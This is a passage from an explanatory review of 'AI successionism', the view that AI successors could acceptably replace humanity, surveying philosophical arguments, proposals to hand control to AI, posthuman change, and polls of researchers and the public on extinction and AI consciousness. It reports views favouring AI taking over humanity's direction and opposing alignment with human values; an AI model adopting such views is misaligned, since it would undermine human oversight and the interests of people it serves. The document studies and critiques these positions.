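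Successionists who expect AI to fill the galaxy with blissful minds will think ten times is easy to reach. But the same reasoning would support replacing humanity with AIs that had a one-in-a-million chance of being conscious, if someone promised a large enough future. Many people would refuse such a gamble, especially since nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

Shiller replies that an objection based on consciousness doesn't address the moral question, because a better theory of consciousness might one day remove the objection. This is a fair point, and someone who opposes replacement only because machines might not be conscious should be ready to change their mind. But in the meantime, the doubt is a good reason to wait, and a delay would matter little if the successors' future would be very long anyway.

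### Why not improve humans, or share the world?

Shiller thinks it will probably be easier to build good lives from scratch than to cure human defects with medicine and genetic engineering, because evolution did not make our bodies easy to fix. Even perfected humans would need food, space and farmland, while artificial creatures might use far less.

He answers the objection that struggle and failure give human life its depth by arguing that designers could include whatever amount of struggle is best. He adds that humans are very unlikely to have exactly that amount already.

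He answers the objection from diversity by saying that an artificial population could live on part of the Earth and return the rest to its natural state. But in a footnote he calls it about as plausible that all animal life should give way too, because wild animals suffer so much.

Shiller does not compare replacement with sharing at any length, although sharing is the stronger alternative. Suppose that humans keep a share *h* of all resources, the successors take the rest, and value is proportional to resources. Replacement is then better than sharing only if *h*(*cS* − *L*) > *H* + *G*. If humans keep one thousandth, the gain from removing them is only one thousandth of what it would be if they held everything. A strict maximiser would still want that thousandth, but anyone who gives humanity's survival even a modest value of its own has much less reason to replace humans.

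### Handover and posthuman change

Two other ideas often go by the name of successionism, although people who support them need not accept the five-step argument.

| View | What happens to present-day humans | What its supporters must believe |
|---|---|---|
| Successionism | They die out | AI successors would be worth more than humanity's continuation |
| Handover | They survive but give up control | AI systems would serve human interests better than human rulers do |
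| Posthuman change | They turn into something else, for instance by uploading their minds | People survive the change and are better off afterwards |

Supporters of handing control to AI argue from human interests. Modest versions would give AI systems a single office, such as a presidency or command of an army. Teslo quotes a more sweeping version from the essayist Scott Alexander, whom she calls the most prominent intellectual in Silicon Valley. If people had built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that it had the goals they intended, Alexander would let it choose its own direction and humanity's. He suggests telling it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

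Someone can support rule by a benevolent AI while thinking that AI systems have no moral status. They may want an AI ruler for its skill, as they would want a good surgeon. Teslo objects that people would live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide. She also doubts that anyone could show that such an AI was benevolent.

The two views become more similar when the handover has no limits, because an AI free to arrange the world as it likes might conclude that replacing humans was best. Supporters of such a handover would answer that a fully aligned AI would never do this against people's interests, so their case depends entirely on getting alignment right. A successionist may not mind much if alignment fails, as long as the AI that takes over is worthy. According to Vox, some even think it wrong to align AI with human values, because AI systems could become morally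 superior to us.

Posthuman change differs because the successors would be transformed humans. Torres argues that the term "AI successionism" is misleading because readers may think it is the only view in Silicon Valley on which the human species should disappear. In Torres's opinion, many technologists who object to newly built machines taking over are content for posthumans to do so. One of Torres's examples is Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who has argued that people will survive superintelligent AI only by merging with machines. Another is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that digital human minds might someday help humanity "transcend its physical limitations".

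Neither statement says that unchanged humans should die out, but Torres argues that they would die out anyway. Torres finds it implausible that ordinary people and posthumans would coexist for long, because ordinary people would be of no use to posthumans and would consume resources that posthumans could put to better use.

Torres's forecast may be wrong. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts, roughly one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output. A civilisation that captured most of that output could support ordinary humans with a tiny fraction of its energy, though it might not choose to. If Torres is right about the outcome, people who hope for coexistence are making a dangerous mistake, but they still don't approve of replacement. A survey that counted them as successionists would exaggerate support for it.

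Doubts about consciousness apply here too. If nobody can tell whether a machine has experiences, nobody can tell whether an uploaded person still does.

### How many AI researchers agree?

No published survey seems to have asked AI researchers whether replacement by AI successors would be acceptable. People in online discussions repeat an estimate that 5 to 10% of people in AI development would accept it, usually without giving a source. The estimate appears to come from a social media post by Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher. He recalled that more than 5% of the AI professionals he had talked to about extinction risk argued that human extinction from AI would be morally okay, and that about another 5% argued it would be a good thing.

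Taken literally, the two groups add up to more than 10%, so the range that people repeat is not quite what he reported. His figure is a recollection, and he gave no count of his conversations. People are more likely to remember a colleague who cheerfully defends the end of humanity than one who says it would be awful. Some of those who argued for extinction may have been testing an argument. He counted only acquaintances with whom the subject had come up, and they are not a random sample of the field. Even if he had drawn 100 researchers at random and found 10 who approved, the true share could easily have been anywhere from 6% to 17%.

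Other evidence shows that some AI researchers hold the view, but not how common it is. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended Faggella's symposium, though they did not necessarily agree with successionism. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella, the organiser, replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with Carson, which suggests he thinks successionists are rare elsewhere.

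Teslo formed a similar impression in San Francisco. She overheard people say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them, but wrote that successionism "doesn't seem like a popular or common position". She found support for handover alarmingly common by comparison. She had lived in the city for only three weeks and based her remarks about both views on conversations.

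Critics often describe the view as more widespread. Truthdig calls it fairly widespread in Silicon Valley and quotes an academic paper that found a related sentiment "alarmingly common" among leading AI researchers and technology leaders. That sentiment was accelerationism, the wish to develop AI quickly and without restrictions, and many accelerationists expect humans to benefit. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports on a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price, who calls successionist technologists "cheerful apocalyptics". Price had previously divided AI leaders into optimists about alignment and people who wanted a halt. His surprise at finding another camp suggests that its members had not been very visible, but his name for them doesn't indicate how many there are.

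The fame of some successionists also makes it harder to judge how common their view is among AI researchers. Page, Verdon and Faggella are influential, but none is known mainly for AI research. Moravec, Sutton and Schmidhuber are well-known researchers, but a field of many thousands could produce three such names whether one in a thousand researchers held the view or one in five did. It is reasonable to believe that successionists are a real minority in the field, but any percentage would be a guess.

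### Why extinction estimates do not measure approval

Journalists often quote large surveys of AI researchers on extinction. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. IFLScience reports that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. On a second question, between 41.2% and 51.4%, depending on the wording, put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment above 10%.

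These are forecasts, and we can't infer approval from a forecast, whether it comes from a researcher or a lay person. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 50% may be horrified by the prospect, while a successionist may put it at 1% because they expect people to resist.

The survey's wording makes it impossible to identify successionists. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* reports that the survey asked about the long-run impact on humanity of machines that can do every task better than people. Respondents divided 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of "extremely bad". A successionist who was certain of replacement and glad of it could put 100% on "extremely bad", because the example matches what they expect, or 100% on "extremely good", because that is how they see it. Either answer would look the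 same as one from someone with the opposite values.

Another problem with the second question is that it groups extinction with permanent disempowerment. A researcher who expects humans to live comfortably under AI rule might count that as disempowerment, so the answers mix replacement with some kinds of handover.

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part in the survey, complained that the questions did not specify how extinction would happen or what the AI could do. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. That is a fair defence of a survey about risk. But van Erven's complaint matters even more when asking whether researchers approve of AI replacing humans, since someone might accept a slow, voluntary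 succession by conscious minds but abhor a massacre by unconscious machines.

Prominent researchers usually present their estimates as warnings when they explain them. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern AI, considers a 10% risk of human extinction "a not unreasonable estimate". Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who warned that most people could die, was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce the danger.

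Some broader evidence suggests that researchers who disagree about the risk of extinction mostly agree that extinction would be bad. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and about cause and effect, and much less about values. Yann LeCun, who considers the risk overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who considers superintelligent AI uncontrollable in the long run, both treated human extinction as unacceptable.

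This suggests that successionism is not what usually separates researchers who worry about extinction from those who don't. But it can't rule out a minority who keep successionist views to themselves, since podcast guests know that the public is listening, and people at Faggella's symposium knew that their view was taboo. Speakers also left many of their values unstated, so the language models had to infer 42.5% of the value judgements across all topics from the rest of what the speaker said. A guest who never mentioned whether extinction would be bad may therefore have seemed to share the usual view.

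## Would the public accept AI successors in place of humanity?

Most people would probably reject replacement by AI successors, but no one seems to have asked a representative sample about it directly in a poll or experiment. Many polls cover related questions, such as whether AI will cause extinction and whether companies should be allowed to build superhuman AI. These polls give some reason to expect opposition, but people's answers to them don't determine what they think about replacement.

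### The nearest thing to a direct question

The closest anyone has come to asking this question seems to be a 2017 online survey. It invited people to pick the future they preferred from 12 that might follow from AI, which the MIT professor Max Tegmark described in his book *Life 3.0*. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarised all 12. In Descendants, "AIs replace humans, but give us a graceful exit", and people come to view the AIs as "worthy descendants", much as proud parents view a child who is cleverer than they are. In Conquerors, AI decides that humans are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources and gets rid of them.

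*Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports the answers of the first 14,866 respondents. They chose to take a survey that accompanied a book about AI, so they were probably much more interested in the subject than the public is, and the sample's size does not correct for that. Tegmark also asked whether people wanted superintelligence (general intelligence far beyond the human level), who should control it, and whether life should spread into the cosmos. None of the published questions is directly about whether AI should replace humans.

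Even with a perfect sample, we could learn little about acceptance from the share who chose Descendants, because people could choose only one favourite out of 12 options.

| What remains | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Humans and superintelligent AI | Libertarian Utopia, Benevolent Dictator, Gatekeeper, Protector God, Enslaved God, Zookeeper |
| Humans without superintelligent AI | Egalitarian Utopia, 1984, Reversion |
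| AI without humans | Conquerors, Descendants |
| Neither | Self-destruction |

Someone who would be content with Descendants but slightly prefers Libertarian Utopia gives the same answer as someone who finds Descendants horrifying. The description also includes human approval of the AIs, since they are responsible for "making us view them" as worthy. They might deserve that opinion or just be very persuasive. The summary also omits whether the AIs are conscious, and many successionists consider consciousness essential.

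### What people reject when they reject being replaced

In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark leads and that campaigns for limits on AI, asked 1,004 likely American voters to choose between two statements (*AI Principles*, 2026). One began "AI should serve people, not replace them", and 80% chose it, while 10% chose the other and 10% were not sure. The respondents came from online panels, whose members sign up to take surveys, and the pollsters weighted them by traits such as age, education and past vote.

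This result does not prove that four in five Americans reject AI successors, because the statement also covered human control, concentration of power, the protection of children, privacy and the liability of AI companies. The alternative was about fast progress and light regulation, and did not suggest that AI should replace anyone. A voter who dislikes regulation but would be appalled by human extinction could not express both views by choosing either statement.

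Many respondents probably also took "replace" to mean replacing people in their jobs. Researchers use the word that way too. The replacement questions in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), for example, are about whether people would want AI systems to manage their medical treatment or teach children in 10 to 20 years.

The institute also asked the same voters about many other principles, and two are more informative. The first is that AI development must not "severely limit humanity's future options or irreversibly reduce our agency". 72% agreed, 7% disagreed and 21% were not sure. An extinct humanity has no options, so anyone who applies this principle consistently should reject most kinds of replacement. A successionist could answer that people who freely choose to die out are using their agency, but few respondents probably had that case in mind.

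The other principle, which 70% agreed with, is that AI systems must not receive legal personhood and "should not be designed such that they would deserve personhood". Taken literally, the second half rules out worthy successors, because they would have to be machines that matter morally. But someone who objects only to chatbots owning property or suing people could agree with the whole sentence because of its first half.

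Only 13% disagreed with the principle on personhood, and some of them were probably not paying attention. In the same poll, 10% disagreed that companies must not be allowed to exploit children through emotional attachment to AI, a view that hardly anyone can sincerely hold. Strong disagreement was between 1% and 4% on the first seven principles and between 6% and 10% on most of the later ones, regardless of topic, which looks like survey fatigue. The share who sincerely want AI systems that deserve personhood may therefore be only a few percent.

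### Fear of extinction by AI

The most detailed data on American attitudes toward advanced AI come from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies digital minds, has run since 2021. Humanist Perspectives' *AI’s Moment is Here. Let’s Get it Right* (2023) reports on questions that the institute added that year. Among respondents, 44% at least somewhat agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction", and 52% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would wipe out humanity.

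The 44% figure probably exaggerates what people expect. If everyone in that 44% had put the chance at 50% or more, the average estimate would be at least 22%, even if everyone else had put it at zero. Yet the Americans in Coleman and colleagues' surveys gave average estimates of only 20% and 15% for extinction from *any* cause in the next 100 years. The AIMS statement has no deadline, which may explain part of the difference, and some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Other wordings produce less alarm. PsyPost's *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* describes a study in which most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI is very bad".

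The 52% who worry about AI ending the human race presumably think this would be bad, which is some evidence against broad support for replacement. But many of them probably pictured hostile machines killing everyone, as in Conquerors, so their answer doesn't show what they would think of a peaceful end. The other 48% are even harder to interpret, because they include people who think AI will never be capable of ending humanity, people who trust engineers to prevent it, and perhaps a few who wouldn't mind.

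### Conscious machines and enhanced humans

*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports results from November and December 2024, the latest AIMS wave with published results. In that wave, 66% of Americans with an opinion supported a ban on developing sentient AI, meaning AI that has feelings or experiences. The 1,099 respondents came from Ipsos and other survey panels, and the researchers balanced the sample to match the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. Support for a ban was 58% in 2021 and 62% in 2023, but the rise may not be real, since those earlier figures may include people with no opinion. The researchers also advise caution about trends.

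The question about banning conscious AI bears more directly on replacement than questions about fear do. Most successionists who set conditions want conscious successors, and a person who wants nobody ever to build conscious AI cannot consistently want that. If every supporter of the ban wanted it to be permanent, at most 34% of those with an opinion would be open to conscious successors. Similarly, 30% of respondents in the poll on AI principles did not agree that AI systems should never be designed to deserve personhood.

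The share of people who would accept AI successors could be higher than a third, because people can support a ban for reasons that wouldn't apply to worthy successors. They may think conscious AI is too dangerous for now, or that companies would mistreat it. Someone who supports a ban to spare machines from suffering may not object to machines that are certain to be happy. Many supporters may also have answered without believing sentient AI was possible, since only 35% of the sample thought it was.

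Pauketat and colleagues asked the same questions of 1,510 Americans on Prolific, the website that supplied participants for many of the extinction studies. Only 57% of them supported the ban. The two samples differed on 82% of the items, and the Prolific users saw less risk in AI and had less moral concern for it. They also had far more experience with it: 64% had talked with an AI system or robot, compared with 29% of the Ipsos sample. Adjusting for such differences did not eliminate the gaps in attitudes. So a study of replacement that used only Prolific would probably reach people less wary of advanced AI than Americans as a whole.

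People seem no keener on changing humans than on building conscious machines. Humanist Perspectives reports that the public was generally opposed to enhancing humans with AI and robotics. This finding is about changing humans, and someone who wouldn't want a brain implant may have no opinion on what should exist after humanity. But it suggests that technologists would probably still face public hostility if they made the successors out of transformed humans.

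Pauketat (2026) writes in *2025 End of Year Summary* that the Sentience Institute ran another wave and a supplement in 2025, but the results do not seem to have appeared yet.

### Superhuman AI

Most Americans surveyed oppose building superhuman AI under present conditions. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. In that survey, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development. In the institute's February 2026 poll of voters, 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there is both strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, while 9% disagreed. In the 2023 AIMS questions, 57% supported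 a ban on AI smarter than humans.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, Tegmark summarised the 2025 poll by claiming that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 95% is everyone who did not back the status quo, which would include anyone who was undecided and anyone who wants superintelligence soon but with a few more rules.

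More importantly for successionism, the condition in these questions is safety, so the answers don't show what people would want once scientists had proved superhuman AI safe. Some would then welcome it as a tool and expect humans to stay in charge forever. Others might trust it enough to let it inherit the world. The demand that AI be "controllable" suggests that most people have a tool in mind, since nobody would be left to control a successor.

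Public support for restrictions also reflects views of the institutions involved. According to Pauketat's summary, research using AIMS data found that perceptions of risk and trust in the government, the AI industry and AI systems predict support for regulation. A person who distrusts AI companies has good reason to oppose superintelligence now, whatever they think of worthy successors built at a later, wiser time.

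Survey respondents may not have the same technology in mind as the researchers. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that AI is a varied and shifting concept. In 2023, 24% of AIMS respondents believed that artificial superintelligence already existed. Any of them who supported a ban on AI smarter than humans may have wanted to ban the chatbots of 2023.

Pollsters usually ask about AI's risks, benefits and regulation. They seem to have neglected whether creating advanced AI would be morally wrong, which is a different question from whether governments should permit it. In a representative survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline* (2026) found that people had mixed opinions of AI and saw both risks and benefits in it. Most opposition to superhuman AI is therefore unlikely to come from a dislike of AI in general.

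### Letting AI govern

Some people who would object to AI successors may be willing to let AI rule. Beliefnet reports a survey in which 41% of young American voters, and 55% of the conservatives among them, supported letting an advanced AI system control most public policy decisions, while 49% of the young voters strongly opposed it. In the same survey, 35% would give AI control of the world's largest militaries, although the question gave the purpose as reducing deaths from war, which makes the idea more attractive.

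These questions are about handing control to AI. Voters who want AI to prevent wars want it to keep people alive, so their answers are no evidence that they support replacing humanity.

These answers seem to conflict with a February 2026 poll in which 83% of likely voters agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. The respondents' ages probably explain some of the difference. But under the principle those voters agreed with, humans should also choose "how and whether to delegate decisions", and someone could agree with this and then choose to delegate nearly everything.

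### Four kinds of respondent

People's attitudes to AI and to replacement can vary independently, so a poll would need to distinguish at least four positions.

| | Could accept worthy successors | Rejects replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Opposes superhuman AI now | Thinks today's companies would build something cruel or unconscious, but would be glad if happy, conscious machines inherited the Earth one day | Thinks AI is dangerous and wants humanity to go on |
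| Welcomes superhuman AI | Hopes it will surpass humans and take their place | Hopes it will cure diseases and make humans rich |

Existing polls roughly measure how many people are in each row, but not how each row divides between the columns. People who want AI to cure diseases are probably far more common than people who want it to take our place. Both groups would be among the minority who oppose a ban, so counting that whole minority as successionists would exaggerate the number of successionists many times over.

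About 70% of participants in Coleman and colleagues' surveys called human extinction bad, and only 7% called it good. Replacement includes human extinction, so people who accept replacement must either not mind extinction or think that successors would make up for it. A majority would accept replacement only if the prospect of successors changed a great many people's minds. Nobody knows how many it would change, because participants were not asked to imagine any successors.

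### A question that would separate the issues

To find out, researchers would have to describe what happens to humans and what the successors are like, changing one detail at a time. The basic question might read as follows.

> Imagine the world 2,000 years from now. AI systems far more capable than any human have built a civilisation of their own. They have feelings and experiences, and nearly all of them live happy lives. There are no humans left. Over many generations, people everywhere freely chose to have fewer children, until no more were born. Nobody was killed or put under pressure, and the last humans lived comfortably.
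>
> 1. How good or bad is this outcome, from −10 (extremely bad) to +10 (extremely good)?
> 2. Would it be acceptable for people today to work towards this outcome? (Yes / No / Don't know)
> 3. Now imagine a world in which humans live about as well as they do today, without any such AI systems. Which world is better? (The world with AI systems / The world with humans / They are equally good / Don't know)

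People who answer "yes" to the question about working towards this outcome count as successionists here. Those who also prefer the world with AI systems hold something closer to Shiller's view that humanity ought to let better beings replace it. The question about good and bad needs a scale that includes zero, because successors could make extinction less bad without making it good. If people rate a peaceful extinction at −7 when nothing follows it and at −4 when happy successors do, they think the successors have some value but still reject replacement.

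Other randomly chosen groups would read versions that differ from the basic one in a single respect.

| Change to the basic version | What a difference in the answers would show |
|---|---|
| No AI systems exist and nothing intelligent follows humanity | Whether successors make up for any of the loss |
| The AI systems have no feelings or experiences | Whether people care if successors are conscious |
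| The AI systems killed all humans painlessly in their sleep | How much of the objection is to killing |
| Humans still exist and live well alongside the AI systems | Whether people want humanity to survive even if AI flourishes |

In the version where humans survive, the researchers would drop or reword the comparison with a humans-only world, because both worlds would then contain humans.

Some participants won't believe the scenario they read. Someone convinced that machines can never feel anything will treat the AI systems in the basic version as unconscious. Similarly, people who doubted that survivors would recover could not answer Parfit's question as he intended. Researchers should therefore ask participants afterwards whether they imagined the AI systems as having feelings and whether they believed that everyone had chosen freely.

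The study would need a large national sample, because the share who accept replacement may be small. Researchers would need about 700 people in each group, or 3,500 for all five, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 10% to 15% between two versions.

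## Which steps of the successionist argument do lay people share?

The typical American thinks AI systems will probably have experiences by the end of this century, so many lay people accept the first step of the successionist argument in the abstract. They are far more doubtful when researchers describe a particular AI, and they usually put humans ahead of other beings, even beings with equally advanced minds. No study seems to have presented people with all five steps, so the evidence on each step comes from research on related subjects, such as chatbots, animals and mind uploading.

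### Can an AI system have experiences?

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as perceiving and feeling things from a point of view of one's own, which includes seeing and hearing as well as pleasure and pain. They recruited the public through Prolific and balanced that sample for sex, age, ethnicity and politics. The AI researchers had all published at leading conferences or in a leading journal in 2022. Only 6.2% of the researchers who received an invitation took part, but the invitation didn't mention consciousness, so people with strong views on it had no special reason to volunteer.

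| Median probability that an AI system | US public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| had subjective experience in 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| will have it by 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| will have it by 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| will never have it | 25% | 10% |

The two groups' forecasts of when this will happen did not differ significantly, but the public gave a higher chance that it never will. People within each group disagreed widely. The public's answers for 2100 had a standard deviation of 36 percentage points, compared with 29 for answers spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so many people must have answered near 0% or 100%.

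The groups also differed on what a machine could do without having experiences. Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no task on the list that a majority of the researchers thought required it. People already use chatbots for therapy, so members of the public who hold this view must think either that the chatbots do it badly or that they have experiences. An AI researcher can be impressed by the same chatbot without concluding that it has experiences.

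People are much more sceptical about a specific AI. In *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, which covers five experiments with 3,455 participants, Ladak and Caviola asked people to imagine advanced future AI systems. Caviola (2025) describes the main scenario in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*. In the year 2200, the participant spends an hour on a video call with a new colleague, Emma, who is warm, friendly and just like any other human. The participant then learns that Emma is an AI built to replicate human psychology, and that experts unanimously agree Emma has feelings.

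Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much Emma has "real feelings, emotions, desires, and other internal mental states". On average they rated Emma below an ant, and 70% rated the ant higher. Other groups read versions in which they had worked with Emma for a year, or in which Emma was an exact digital replica of a human brain, had a lifelike robotic body, or had a biological body with a chip in place of the brain. None of these changes raised Emma's average rating much above the ant's.

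People can expect conscious AI this century and still rate Emma below an ant, partly because a forecast covers any AI system, so someone can expect one to have experiences without believing that Emma does. The definitions also differ. A machine that only sees colours would meet Dreksler and colleagues' definition, but the people rating Emma had to judge feelings and desires. Dreksler and colleagues warn that people may be more sceptical when a question stresses pleasure and pain. Caviola adds that people may be unable to imagine how convincing such an AI would be.

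In Ladak and Caviola's research, 44% of participants said that AI can never have feelings, 31% were unsure and 25% thought it possible. Many explained their ratings of Emma by saying that it wasn't biological. In another study that Caviola describes, participants read that a "digital human" had exactly the same capacity for suffering and pleasure as a biological one, but still rated it only about half as sentient. They apparently didn't believe the text, and some readers of a scenario about conscious successors probably wouldn't either.

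However, individual ratings often differed greatly from the average. Many participants rated the most advanced systems very low while others rated them very high, so some lay people would already accept the first step for a machine like Emma.

Specialists are more confident than lay people. Most participants in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, thought digital minds were possible in principle. PRISM, an organisation that works on sentient AI, interviewed Caviola in *A Future with Digital Minds?*, which gives the experts' probability as 90%. The survey counted only minds at least comparable to a human's, and Caviola was fairly sure that a lower standard would have produced a higher figure.

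In a study by the psychologist Clara Colombatto and Fleming, which Caviola cites, two thirds of participants gave ChatGPT more than zero for consciousness, but the median score was 16 out of 100. That score is closer to not ruling out consciousness than to believing that ChatGPT is conscious. The public seems more convinced than experts that AI is conscious in a University of Waterloo press release, which quotes Colombatto as saying that for most of the general public, "AI consciousness is already a reality".

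### Would those experiences give it moral status?

Even someone who is sure that an AI has experiences may not think that the AI matters for its own sake. Dreksler and colleagues asked members of the public and AI researchers to suppose they were confident that an AI system had subjective experience, then asked how society should treat it. Both groups were divided on whether to protect its welfare for its own sake, a question very close to whether it has moral status.

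They were more supportive of particular protections, and more people agreed than disagreed that such systems should receive respect, legal protection and the kind of care people give to pets. Large majorities also wanted the systems to have duties, such as being honest and accountable. Support was lowest for autonomy, civil and political rights such as voting, and "computing rights", which include access to energy and the chance for self-development. Among the public, 49% favoured computing rights, compared with 35% of the researchers.

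This pattern suits a well-treated servant or pet better than a successor. AI systems that inherited the world would govern themselves and control the world's energy supply, two of the things people were least willing to grant them. So a person could accept that AI has moral status, and want laws against cruelty to it, without thinking it should ever replace humanity.

The same respondents were divided on whether such systems should exist. Of the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, and 31% disagreed. Of the researchers, 17% agreed and 59% disagreed. The public was less favorable to a government ban, which 31% supported and 41% opposed. Among those who took a side, 43% wanted a ban, whereas the AIMS survey found majorities for a ban on sentient AI. Public opposition to conscious AI seems to depend a good deal on how the question is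 asked.

People's behaviour also provides evidence. In *Reluctance to Harm AI*, Allen and colleagues had 394 Prolific users play a game with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that the researchers had instructed to claim it could suffer. In each of three rounds, participants could "harm" the AI to earn a small amount of money. If they did, it described its pain at length and pleaded with them to stop. If they didn't, it thanked them.

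Participants took money to harm the AI in an average of 1.8 of the three rounds, or 60% of the time, though Allen and colleagues emphasise their hesitation. Most of those who declined did not believe that the AI would feel pain. The average rating of the AI's capacity to suffer was 9.5 before the game and 15.1 after it, on a scale where 100 is a human's capacity. Many said that harming the AI was "just wrong", or that it would show bad character or a tendency to harm others.

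These reasons to treat an AI decently would apply almost as well to a toy dog. They don't support the first step of the successionist argument, because someone can refrain from hurting an AI for the sake of their own character without thinking that the AI matters for its own sake. Even someone who refrains out of real pity only wants to avoid hurting an AI that exists, and that is no reason to create billions more.

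### Does it matter who has the good life?

The second step is that a happy life counts the same whoever lives it. Larry Page's complaint about "speciesism" is that people don't accept this. Speciesism means giving others less weight merely because they belong to another species. Most research on it has compared humans with animals.

People may favour humans because they think humans have richer minds, which would be compatible with the second step. In the six studies of *Humans First*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) tried to separate this explanation from a preference for humans as a species. Participants decided whether to prioritise humans or animals, and some read that the animals had mental capacities equal to the humans' or more advanced. Most still put the humans first. Participants also gave more weight to individuals with more advanced minds, but not enough to cancel out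 the preference for their own species.

In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021), Wilks and colleagues asked adults and children aged five to nine to choose between saving people and saving dogs or pigs, in varying numbers. Most adults chose one person even over 100 dogs or pigs. Children often chose several dogs over one person, which suggests that adults have learned to prioritize humans so strongly.

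If people treat AI systems as they treat animals, most of them will not put AI first, even if AI systems have superior minds. In line with this, Dreksler and colleagues found far less support for protecting AI systems with subjective experience than for protecting animals or the environment. Support was close to that for protecting businesses. Caviola mentions the term "substratism" for prejudice against a mind because it runs on silicon instead of flesh. But it is hard to tell here whether respondents were prejudiced or didn't believe that the AI had experiences. They were supposed to be confident that it did, but the study of the digital human suggests that many people can't suppose this even when a researcher asks them to.

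There is some evidence that people would care more about AI systems if they believed those systems were sentient. Caviola notes that people tend to care more about an animal or a human group the more sentience they attribute to it. But many people who agree that pigs can suffer still eat them. In *What will society think about AI consciousness?*, Caviola, Sebo and Birch (2025) use attitudes to animals to argue that social and economic factors, as well as psychological ones, shape what people think about other minds. A society that depended on the labour of AI systems would have a strong motive to deny that those systems feel anything.

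A successionist could object that rescue dilemmas don't test the second step. A mother who saves her own child from a fire instead of two strangers may think that mothers should save their own children, without thinking that her child's life is worth more than theirs. *Humans First* gives this objection some support, because many participants thought that every species should put its own members first. They would presumably expect intelligent machines to favour machines. Others thought that humans were more valuable in an absolute sense, and only they clearly reject the second step.

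The objection doesn't help successionists much, though. If it is right for humans to favour humans, then it is permissible for them to prefer a human future to a better artificial one, just as the mother may prefer her child. This is close to Samuel's view that humans need not give way to beings whom an impartial judge would rate higher. Someone can therefore accept the second step as a claim about value and still reject the conclusion.

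The dilemmas also differ from the choice that Shiller describes. They involve dogs and people who already exist and are all in danger, whereas a choice about successors determines who will come to exist. People's partiality towards their own species may be stronger or weaker when nobody's life is at stake.

### Would successors have better lives than ours?

Researchers have hardly asked lay people about the third step, that AI successors could achieve more value than humans. Some people should find it attractive, because Shiller promises lives without ageing, cruelty or hopeless desires, much like the utopia that led most British and American participants to judge extinction uniquely bad. People who judge a population partly by its average happiness should also think well of a population designed to be happy.

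But someone who thinks that even Emma feels no more than an ant will expect little happiness in each successor. The successors' value would then have to come from their enormous numbers, and large numbers of happy individuals have only a weak effect on people's judgments.

In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 59% of the public also agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it, and 14% disagreed. Among AI researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. Neither group reached a consensus on whether such systems would behave more morally towards humans. The perceived danger is likely to affect whether people consider AI successors worthy, even though a successionist would be correct to say that being dangerous to humans isn't the same as lacking value.

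### Could a successor be a continuation of humanity?

In the fourth step, successionists claim that the value of humanity's own continuation doesn't outweigh the gain from replacement. Some evidence suggests that people disagree, including their preference for a long future over a crowded one. But someone who wants humanity to continue might be satisfied if the successors were in some sense still us. The closest research on this question is about mind uploading.

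Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, report four studies from 2018 with 952 American and Finnish participants, who read a story based on an idea from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In the story, a scientist puts tiny machines into his body, and they replace his brain cells one at a time while copying each cell's functions to a computer. When the last cell has been replaced, his body collapses and he wakes up inside the computer.

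In one of the studies, 160 visitors to a Finnish library read versions in which the mind ended up in a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee. The destination made no detectable difference to how much they approved of the scientist's action. Laakasuo and colleagues infer that people condemn the transfer itself. With only about 40 people in each group, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. In another study, with 221 visitors, it made no detectable difference whether the scientist's heart stopped or kept beating after his brain activity ceased.

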